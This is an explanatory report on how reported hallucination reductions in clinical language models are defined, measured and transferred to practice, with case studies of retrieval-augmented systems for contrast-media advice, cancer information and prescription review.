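# Hallucination reductions reported for clinical language models, and how far they hold in real practice

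## What a claim of fewer hallucinations means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and with enough training it can produce fluent answers, summaries and letters on almost any subject. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on models of this kind. The prediction step does not check sentences against the facts, so a wrong drug dose can appear in the same confident prose as a right one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false or unsupported output that the model presents as fact.

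Doctors already use AI for many reading and writing tasks. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise patients' charts, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to help with diagnosis. Far more patients than doctors use chatbots directly. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions.

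Many papers now describe ways to make medical models hallucinate less. The most common is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages in a collection of trusted documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The papers report the percentage by which hallucinations fell, sometimes to zero. The meaning of that percentage depends first on what the researchers counted as a hallucination, which varies between papers.

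### Factuality errors, faithfulness errors and omissions

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with medical knowledge. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (Kim et al., 2025) describes a model that recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant. Doctors generally avoid that antibiotic in pregnancy, and amoxicillin treats the disease safely.

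A faithfulness error is a statement that the source does not support, even if the statement is true. The source may be a patient's record, a recording of a consultation or a retrieved document. Suppose a summary lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, for a diabetic patient whose record mentions no medication. The patient may well take metformin, but the summary is still unfaithful because readers will assume that the drug is on record. Kim and colleagues also reproduce a transcript in which speech-recognition software inserted "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that does not exist, into a speaker's account of a viral illness.

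A statement can also be faithful to its source and still be false. For example, a model may accurately repeat an old guideline's recommendation for a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. Any system that answers from a document collection can make this error, however closely it follows the documents.

An omission is clinically relevant information that the output should contain but does not. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model listed a patient's symptoms in chronological order: fatigue, weak legs, loose teeth, bruises, bleeding gums. It left out the gastric bypass the patient had six years earlier, which reduces how much nourishment the body absorbs. One of the physicians who reviewed the answer called this omission crucial to the diagnosis, but someone who read only the timeline would find no false statement in it.

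That physician marked the missing operation as a hallucination, but other researchers would not have. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, which compares a model's work on literature reviews with that of human reviewers, lists omission, fabrication, misclassification and misinterpretation as separate categories. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a test of chatbot answers about a disease of the hip joint, defines a hallucination as a factual assertion that the chosen guidelines contradict or do not support, and it records minor safety-related omissions on a separate safety scale. A system that writes less has fewer chances to state something false and more chances to leave something out, so a count that excludes omissions will make it look better.

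Papers agree more on the split between factuality and faithfulness, but the details vary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the general literature, divides factuality errors into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications. *HAD* (2025) has eleven fine-grained categories and requires that the output appear credible, which would exclude obvious nonsense. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it. It also counts answers that ignore the user's instructions as faithfulness errors, so an accurate reply at twice the requested length could qualify.

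*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes some of the published definitions as inconsistent or even contradictory. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* gives differing definitions as one reason for not combining the results of its 21 sources into a single estimate. Only five of those sources were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

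Kim and colleagues use a broad definition made for medicine. It covers output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent, or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, but only if the fault could change a clinical decision. A wrong date that no doctor would act on might therefore not count. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* discusses a similar medical definition and observes that it goes beyond factuality, since it includes misleading information and the possibility of harm. Such definitions make sense in a hospital, but they make hallucinations harder to count, because the assessor has to judge the text and then guess what a clinician would do with it.

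### The five parts of a reported reduction

Behind every reported reduction there are five things:

1. A query set, meaning the questions, cases or records that the researchers gave to the systems.
2. Two systems, one with the new method and one without it. The one without it is the baseline.
3. A definition of hallucination.
4. A judge, either a person or another language model, who applies the definition to each output.
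5. A count turned into a rate, which means dividing the hallucinations by the number of answers, sentences or some other unit.

In an invented example, researchers put the same 100 questions to a baseline system and a new one. Two doctors read the answers and find a hallucination in 8 of the baseline's and 2 of the new system's, so the hallucination rates are 8% and 2% of answers.

The absolute reduction is one rate minus the other, 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. That is 6 fewer bad answers in every 100, or about one for every 17 questions. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the baseline rate, 6 ÷ 8 = 75%, which is the proportion of the old errors that went away. The relative reduction alone doesn't show the starting or final rate. It is 75% for a fall from 80% to 20% and also for a fall from 0.8% to 0.2%. In the first case, one answer in five is still wrong, and few hospitals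 would want the system. In the second, the baseline was already right more than 99 times in 100, and the new method prevents six errors per thousand answers. Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know the remaining error rate at least as much as the relative reduction.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the relative reduction. If a new system hallucinates on 2 of 100 questions, that is a 90% reduction from a baseline that hallucinated on 20, but no reduction from one that hallucinated on 2. A paper that compares its method with an old or weak model can therefore report a large improvement over a model that nobody would now install.

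The definition of a hallucination can change the reported reduction just as much. Suppose that five of the baseline's eight bad answers contained a statement that was true but absent from the reference documents, while the other three, and both of the new system's bad answers, contained one that was medically false. If the definition covers both faithfulness and factuality, the reduction is still 75%. If it covers only factuality, the same 200 answers read by the doctors give rates of 3% and 2%, a reduction of 1 point, or 33%.

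### Errors in the text, errors in decisions, harm to patients

All of these figures measure errors in text. People tend to read them as measures of harm to patients, but an error can be stopped at several steps before it reaches a patient.

If a model summarising a patient's chart adds a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, a hallucination study would count that as one error. A doctor who checks the chart or asks the patient will remove the allergy before it affects treatment. If the doctor trusts the summary instead, they may prescribe a different antibiotic. That antibiotic may cure the infection just as well, and the patient would be harmed only if it failed or caused side effects that penicillin would not have caused. If the patient does not need an antibiotic that day, the false allergy may stay in the record for years before it affects their treatment.

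The rate of harm is the rate of errors in the text multiplied by the share of those errors that reach a decision and the share of those decisions that hurt someone. In a hypothetical example, if 8% of summaries contain an error, one in ten of those errors reaches a decision, and one in ten of those decisions hurts someone, then 8 summaries in 10,000 lead to harm. Cutting the error rate to 2% would lower that to 2 in 10,000, provided that the remaining errors reach decisions and cause harm as often as the old ones did.

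There is no particular reason to expect patient harm to fall in proportion to the rate of text errors. If six of every eight errors were absurdities that any doctor would notice, and the new method removed only those, the error rate would fall by 75% but the number of harmed patients would stay the same. Or the method might remove only one error in eight, but the dangerous one, such as a tenfold overdose that looks plausible on the page. Patients would then be much safer, though the paper would report a reduction of only 12.5%.

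It is still reasonable to count text errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, justify checking consultation summaries against the source because a mismatch can lead to miscommunication and so put patients at risk. This is plausible, but a study that checks only the text cannot show how many errors lead to harm.

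Clinicians' impressions are weak evidence about hallucinations. Kim and colleagues ran an online survey between September and December 2024, received 70 complete responses, and report that 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who have had a bad experience with a tool may be more likely to answer a survey about its mistakes. The respondents were also not all clinicians. Of the 75 people who took part, 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers or scientists (the largest group), and 15 were data scientists or analysts. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so fewer than 70 people must have answered those questions.

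Nearly everyone in the same survey had encountered hallucinations, but of the 59 people who rated the impact on their own work, 31 called it low or nonexistent and 7 called it high or very high. Most of those who described how they dealt with hallucinations checked the output against other sources. These answers fit the idea that many errors go no further than the text, but 59 people's ratings cannot establish how many, and respondents could not have reported errors they failed to notice.

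### Construct validity and transfer

Even a figure meant to describe only text may not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers use questionnaires to study things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire has construct validity if its scores track anxiety and not, for instance, how willing people are to admit to it.

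*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Medical benchmarks draw heavily on licensing exams for doctors, but researchers use them to claim that models encode clinical knowledge or reason like physicians. The paper argues that researchers can and should test whether exam performance reflects those abilities. Its proof-of-concept experiments with real clinical data found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

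If every query in a hallucination test has an answer somewhere in the document collection, the test measures how accurately a system reports documents that contain the answer. That result is useful, but a paper that calls it "the hallucination rate" claims more than the test measured. In a clinic, some questions will have no answer in the collection, and the test doesn't show how the system responds to them.

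Transfer is how well a test result holds in actual use. Even an accurate result can transfer badly if the mix of cases is different in practice. Suppose the new system from the earlier example hallucinates in 1% of its answers to simple questions and 11% of its answers to complicated ones, while the baseline hallucinates in 8% of both. On a test set with nine simple questions for every complicated one, the overall rates are 2% and 8%, the same 75% reduction as before. In a clinic where half the questions are complicated, the new system's rate is 6% and the baseline's is still 8%, so the reduction is only 25%.

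## Why researchers test on synthetic and small query sets

Few researchers test models on the mix of questions that a clinic gets. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in *JAMA*, covered 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024, and only 5% used real patient care data. Most of the others used synthetic queries, which are questions or cases that a person or model wrote for a test. Medical exam questions were especially common.

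Later reviews found more real data, though still in a minority of studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 187 studies on eye care. Of these, 45 (24.1%) used real patient data, while 94 (50.3%) used only virtual patients or general questions not about a particular case. The other 48 (25.7%) described their data too vaguely for the reviewers to tell. Even if all 48 used real data, the total would be just under half. Only five studies (2.7%) looked at calibration and uncertainty, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

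*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the review closest in subject to the hallucination-reduction papers. Its 157 studies all tested health care systems that retrieve documents, and 49 (31.2%) used real patient data. The proportion was similar in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, where 21 of 31 studies used synthetic or curated cases. These reviews cover different fields and sort studies differently, so the rise from 5% to about 30% may not be a trend.

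Researchers can obtain real records. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 196 studies that used them. The review excluded synthetic data, so it doesn't measure how common such data are. Most of the studies (62.2%) concerned decision support. Only 11 tested summaries and 10 tested communication with patients, although many of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey already use AI to summarise charts and draft replies.

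The query sets are also small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 papers from 2023. Among the studies that had medical professionals judge the answers and reported how many queries they used, 64.3% used 50 or fewer, and only three used more than 200. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* compared models on seven questions, with two surgeons as judges.

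### Privacy law and ethics review

The law protects information in medical records, in the United States mainly through the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) write that AI developers can therefore obtain few real consultations, face ethical questions about consent and misuse, and have to remove identifying details from the consultations they do obtain. Haider and colleagues instead had four chatbots write 40 plastic surgery consultations. Each transcript took 23.6 seconds on average, the subscriptions cost about $57 a month in total, and the study needed no ethics approval. A retrieval study on contrast media, the substances that make organs and blood vessels show up on scans, was also exempt from ethics review because its cases were simulated.

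The invented patients were convenient but lacked variety. Although three clinically trained raters gave the transcripts high marks for realism, all 40 patients were women, including those having hand or eyelid surgery. None was over 65, and ten were named Maria.

Privacy law makes real patient data harder to use but does not rule them out. Researchers can take old records and strip out the names, and *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* gives ethics and privacy as the reason most of its 30 studies worked this way. Researchers also need a lawful place to run the model, since pasting a patient's notes into a public chatbot may breach privacy rules. Papers often leave unclear how this was handled, and 34 of the 40 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* did not indicate whether they had used a HIPAA-compliant model.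 A team without a legal department or a secure server can avoid these problems by writing its own cases.

### The cost of expert reading

Someone also has to read the answers. Suppose a team puts 100 queries to two systems, and two doctors each spend five minutes on every answer. The times and pay in this example are assumptions, but the multiplication applies to any study:

100 queries × 2 systems × 2 raters × 5 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

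At $150 an hour, that costs $5,000. Testing 1,000 queries would cost $50,000 and take 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. Asking every question three times to see whether the answers vary would triple the cost and the time. About 70% of the expert-judged studies in Lee and colleagues' review did no repeat measurements.

Real cases take longer to read. If the doctors have to search a patient's chart before they can judge an answer, and each reading takes 20 minutes as a result, the 100-query study takes 133 hours. A short invented case has all the relevant facts on one page. The time needed for reading therefore encourages researchers to use synthetic queries, and to use fewer queries overall.

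The published numbers fit this explanation. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, found that studies of clinical decision support had a median of two raters and 22 outputs. Larger tests would be desirable because decision support is among the riskier uses, but Tam and colleagues suggest that the raters it requires are harder and more expensive to recruit. Du and colleagues call it impractical for physicians to review every output thoroughly. They found 35 automatic text measures that could evaluate outputs more cheaply, but only three studies had checked how well such measures correlated with expert judgement, and none found a strong correlation.

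### Rare dangers, known answers and shared tests

Researchers would still have reason to invent cases even if real records were free and open to everyone, partly because the most dangerous situations may be rare. If a particular drug interaction comes up in one of every 1,000 questions, a random sample of 100 real questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. A pharmacist could write 20 questions about it in an afternoon, but the mix of cases would then no longer match a clinic's.

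Invented cases also come with known answers. The author picks a diagnosis and writes symptoms and test results to match, whereas the diagnosis in a real record may be uncertain or wrong. Errors are hard to count without an agreed answer. But a case written to fit a diagnosis is probably easier to solve than a real one. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* says that synthetic and curated cases may overestimate performance because they leave out the ambiguity and incomplete notes of actual practice.

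Researchers also use invented cases because they can publish them in full, which lets others repeat the test on another model. Hospitals can rarely release patients' records so freely. Many researchers still don't share all their test material. Of the papers reviewed in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, about two-thirds shared all their prompts, fewer than half shared all the chatbots' responses, and more than a quarter (27.0%) did not explain where their prompts came from.

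### Preference for positive results

Journals and researchers may prefer to publish favorable results. Chance affects small studies more than large ones, so small studies of the same method will produce both favorable and disappointing results. If mostly the favorable ones are published, the average published reduction in hallucinations will be larger than the true one, and researchers will see a small test as a good enough way to get a paper published.

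The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. Du and colleagues list as a limitation that their literature may have a publication bias in favour of positive results, but they did not measure it. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* raises a related worry. Most of its studies asked the model each question only once, or reported only one answer, so readers cannot rule out that researchers picked the best response. Both concerns remain suspicions, because measuring the bias would require knowing about tests that researchers ran and never reported.

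### Tested models and current models

Developers release new models during the months that writing and peer review take. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay in 5,775 medical papers that named a model in the title or abstract. In early 2023, the newest model in a paper was on average about four months old at publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the average was 18 months. Researchers moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset a little over half of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

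These figures may be somewhat too high, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, the chatbot's original model, and a paper whose abstract mentions only ChatGPT may have tested a later one. Old models are common in the literature, though. In the final version of Du and colleagues' review, published in January 2026, the models that appeared most often in the studies were GPT-4 (60.2%) and GPT-3.5 (57.7%). OpenAI had released both by March 2023.

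Randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial used a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints, which authors post before peer review. On average, trials were 2.8 model generations behind the best available and preprints were 1.7 behind. The gap arose because 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found no real difference between trials and other designs. This suggests that the gap comes more from the choice of model than from slow research, although only 22 trials named a current family, too few to rule out some effect of slowness.

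In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found the same problem across medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. On an index of general ability, the median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. But only 18.4% of full texts gave the test date, so the researchers had to estimate it for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Published studies do seem to use models that are behind the best of their day, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

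When a study tests an old model, both the baseline rate and the reduction it reports can be out of date. Suppose retrieval cut hallucinations from 20% of answers to 5% with a 2024 model, a 75% reduction. If a 2026 model hallucinates in 6% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it, the reduction is 33%, and a hospital might reasonably wonder whether the document collection is worth maintaining. The reduction could also grow if newer models make better use of the documents they receive.

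Researchers can't work out a new model's hallucination rate from its release date. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models generally scored higher, but models from the same period differed so much that it advises against treating recency as a guide to clinical performance. Researchers therefore have to rerun the test for each new model, which is easier with a small set of invented cases than with a new batch of patients' records.

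### The case for starting with invented reports

Mergen, Spitzl and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, make a good argument for synthetic data. They tested whether a model could work out from a written scan report how far a cancer had spread. Doctors record this in three parts: T for the extent of the original tumour, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for spread to distant organs. Two nuclear medicine physicians wrote 108 fictitious reports from a template. They left out the stage, included some ambiguous wording, and had at least one other radiologist check each report. The university's ethics board approved the study and waived consent because there were no real patients.

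The best of the four models, GPT-4o, scored 0.99 for N and M and 0.79 for T under one of the study's two staging systems. The score here roughly equals the share of correct answers. The weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.50 for T. Mergen and colleagues argue that invented reports let them choose which stages to test, balance the tumour types and keep the wording consistent without exposing patients' data. They call such a test "an essential preparatory step" before trying the models on real reports.

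The case for testing on fictional reports is strong when a model fails. GPT-4o got about a fifth of the T stages wrong on reports that specialists had written from a template, and finding this out required no patient records. A good result is less informative. Mergen and colleagues saw no fabricated findings, but they warn that hallucinations remain a risk, particularly with real-world data. Using fictional reports also didn't keep the study current, as it came out in December 2025 but tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

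Preliminary tests are useful mainly if clinical tests follow. Of the 157 retrieval studies in Zhao and colleagues' review, 140 tested their systems only offline, outside any clinical workflow. Two included a prospective clinical study, and three covered use or monitoring in care. Some of the other systems may have gone on to such tests since, as the review includes papers from as late as May 2026.

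## How retrieval studies arrive at a rate near zero

Some studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) report no hallucinations, while others find little or no benefit. Much of the difference comes from which documents, questions and baseline the researchers chose.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

The developers of a RAG system first gather documents, such as guidelines or textbooks, and a program splits them into short passages. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program looks for the passages with the closest vectors.

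The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A passage at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the program would choose the first passage.

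The program then puts the best few passages into the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. The model can still write an answer that doesn't follow the passages.

Errors can enter at any of these steps, and *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) classifies them by step. Splitting a document in the wrong place might put a drug's dose in one passage and the warning to halve it in kidney disease in the next. The search can also return passages on the wrong subject. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe a system that was asked "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" and retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. The model then described the character.

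Even if the search finds the right passage, the passage may not reach the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. Retrieving more passages made the evidence more likely to reach the model, but answers were best with a moderate number, possibly because a larger number gave the model more irrelevant text to sort through.

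A model can also misuse the passages it receives. Kim, Sohn and colleagues' system, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered that 400 mg was the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard adult dose, but they weren't about which dose is safest. When the passages don't contain the answer, the model may also make one up.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) breaks down one system's errors on medical exam questions. In 35.9% of them, the search found no relevant page, and in another 19.7% it found one but a later filter discarded it. In 29.5%, the model received a relevant page but reasoned wrongly from it. In the other 14.9%, the system rewrote its search query and the new query strayed from the subject. Only one person assigned the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

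Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each step for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The system searched a large collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and gave the model 16 passages per question. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, cited about a quarter.

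With retrieval, the share of answers free of factual errors fell 6 percentage points from 68% for GPT-4o and 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, so these small declines are uncertain. But neither model showed the clear improvement that should have appeared if retrieval had removed most hallucinations.

### Contrast-media advice: 8% to 0%

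Iodinated contrast media, given for some CT scans, can cause allergic reactions and kidney damage, so doctors consult radiologists about who can have them and at what dose. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval could improve the advice of Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model hallucinated in 8 of 100 synthetic consultations without retrieval and in none with it.

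The researchers defined a hallucination as a clinically incorrect or guideline-inconsistent statement that could change a patient's treatment. Their examples include a missing contraindication (a reason not to give the substance), so the count covered some omissions. In one listed error, the model suggested 5 to 10 mL of contrast medium for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it calculated the dose from the child's weight and suggested 22.5 to 30 mL.

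The test cases and the document collection had much in common. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the cases, and two radiologists revised them to fit the guidelines of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the European Society of Urogenital Radiology (ESUR). The collection drew on both organisations' guidelines, along with hospital protocols and other literature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also drafted the collection, as questions and answers, which two radiologists then edited.

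The collection had only 66 passages averaging 337 characters, about 22,000 characters in total, which is roughly the length of one journal article. The system gave the model four passages per case. One sample entry is a question about what precautions to take when giving contrast media to patients with poor kidney function, followed by a list of those precautions. A test case about such a patient would have been easy to match with it.

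The same guidelines shaped the cases, the documents and the definition of an error, so the test mainly measures how well the system handles questions that its documents were written to answer. A hospital building such a tool would sensibly start from those guidelines too.

Wada and colleagues also gave the cases to three cloud models without retrieval: GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of them hallucinated either. Four of the five systems therefore scored zero, so the hallucination count could not show which of the four was best.

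The replies did differ in quality. A radiologist who did not know which system wrote each reply ranked the five replies to each case from best to worst. Gemini had an average rank of 1.36, Claude 2.09, GPT-4o mini 3.21, Llama with retrieval 3.54 and Llama alone 4.80. Only this radiologist screened the replies for hallucinations in the main test. Even zero hallucinations in 100 cases would be consistent with a true rate of a few percent.

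Three language models also judged the replies, and all three ranked Llama with retrieval above GPT-4o mini, the reverse of the radiologist's ranking. Wada and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to response time, which the model judges included in their scores and the radiologist ignored. Llama with retrieval took 2.6 seconds on average, and GPT-4o mini took 4.9.

Wada and colleagues write that the zero rate means the replies contained no clinically dangerous misinformation, not that they were perfect, and that radiologists must still make the final decisions. They warn that synthetic cases may not reproduce the missing information, uncertainty and time pressure of real consultations. They also say that the cloud models' zero probably reflects the controlled test and might not hold under harder conditions. The same reasoning applies to the zero for Llama with retrieval.

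The publicity left out much of this caution. *How Retrieval-Augmented AI Boosts Radiology Consults While Safeguarding Patient Privacy* (2025), a press release from the lead researcher's university, Juntendo, quotes Wada as saying that "reducing hallucinations to zero is a safety breakthrough". It calls the system's results safer than the cloud models' without mentioning that those models also scored zero. It says the system closed the performance gap with them, whereas the paper's abstract says that gaps persist. It also claims "expert-level performance", although no human expert answered the cases for comparison.

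Two days later the news site Healthcare in Europe ran much of the same text as *Eliminating LLM hallucinations in radiology with RAG*. Both articles mention that the cases were simulated and that AI judges preferred the new system, but they leave out that the radiologist preferred GPT-4o mini and that only one radiologist looked for hallucinations.

### Cancer information: about 40% to 0%

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built six Japanese-language chatbots to answer the public's questions about cancer. Two of them retrieved passages from the Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center. Two used the top results of a Google search, and two had no documents. One chatbot in each pair ran on GPT-4 and the other on the older GPT-3.5.

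The test had 62 questions. The researchers made 31 of them by turning material from the cancer website into questions of the form "What is…?" or "Could you explain…?". They based the other 31 on posts to the public question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers, and made sure the cancer website did not cover them. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained invented names or terms, incorrect information, or claims without evidence that could cause medical harm.

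| Documents | Model | Questions answered (of 62) | Hallucinations (of 62) | Hallucinations on covered questions (of 31) | Hallucinations on other questions (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 (35%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | None answered |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 30 (48%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (6%) | None answered |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 (48%) | 8 (13%) | 2 (6%) | 6 (19%) |
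| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 (81%) | 14 (23%) | 3 (10%) | 11 (35%) |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 (100%) | 23 (37%) | 12 (39%) | 11 (35%) |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 (100%) | 25 (40%) | 15 (48%) | 10 (32%) |

The chatbot with no hallucinations left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. It was right to decline 31 of these, because the website had nothing on them, but the website did cover the other nine. Nishisako and colleagues call these nine missed answers a technical problem to solve and suggest that the search or the database structure may have caused them. GPT-3.5 with the same website answered all but one of the covered questions and made two errors.

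The Google chatbots used less reliable documents. When asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, both named turkey tail, a claim without good evidence. GPT-4 without documents gave the same answer. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages that Google returned, but they suspect that some contained misinformation.

### Prescription review: 42 to 10

The contrast-media cases and many of the cancer questions were written for the test, but Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used real prescriptions. They randomly sampled 213 from a teaching hospital's outpatient clinics in October and November 2025 and anonymized them. They then used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to check for problems such as a wrong dose or a drug that did not suit the diagnosis. The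 model ran on the hospital's own server.

The system searched by drug code rather than by meaning. It used the code in the hospital's records to look up each drug's package insert, the official leaflet on its uses, doses and risks, and gave the model the relevant sections. This avoids the poison ivy problem because codes can't partly match, and the system flags any drug without a match for a pharmacist to check. All the drugs in the 213 prescriptions had a match.

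Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination whenever the model's assertions contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them, a relative reduction of 76%. It hallucinated on 33 prescriptions only without the inserts and on one only with them.

The inserts helped much less with interactions between drugs. Of the original 42 hallucinations, 16 were invented interactions, 19 were wrong advice on doses and 7 were false statements about what a drug is for. With the inserts, interaction errors fell from 16 to 8, while all the others fell from 26 to 2. The remaining interaction errors were mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model adds information that isn't in the inserts when those for several drugs overlap. The typical prescription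 in the sample had only two drugs, so a clinic whose patients take many medicines might see a smaller reduction.

The count would exclude any false statements in the model's reasons for approving a prescription, because the pharmacists checked only the problems it reported. None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study could not test whether the model would detect one.

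### Test questions that match the documents

All three studies gave the model documents that closely fitted the task. The cancer study shows how much this can matter, because it also included questions that the trusted website did not cover. Adding Google results to GPT-3.5 cut hallucinations from 15 to 3 on the covered questions, but on the others they went from 10 to 11. With GPT-4, hallucinations fell from 12 to 2 on the covered questions and from 11 to 6 on the others. The Google chatbots were not limited to the cancer website, so the website's coverage may just indicate which subjects have good information online.

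*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. For each question, a radiologist who knew the correct answer wrote an explanation of why it was correct, typically about 32 words long. The researchers call this clean evidence. They also made a version with one added sentence that was distracting or partly conflicting but was not allowed to make the correct answer wrong.

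They gave 34 models the questions with each kind of evidence, with no documents, and with passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, a large radiology reference site. A high-risk error was a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on it. The table gives averages over all 34 models.

| What the models received with the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
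|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages from an ordinary search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

Giving the models clean evidence cut high-risk errors by 78%, while giving them the results of an ordinary search cut those errors by 20%. The models were the same, so the gap comes from the search usually returning less helpful evidence. A multi-step search, in which a program plans and runs several searches and writes up the results, produced more correct answers than the ordinary search but also slightly more high-risk errors.

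The distracting sentence reduced accuracy only slightly, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%. The disturbance was mild because the explanation of the right answer was still there. Real documents can contradict each other or all be out of date.

Results with clean evidence are an upper limit, since no real system has an expert who already knows the answer to each question. The conditions in the three hallucination studies fall somewhere between clean evidence and an ordinary search. The covered questions in the cancer study are probably the closest to clean evidence, because the researchers wrote them from pages in the collection. The contrast-media system had to search, but only through 66 passages on one subject.

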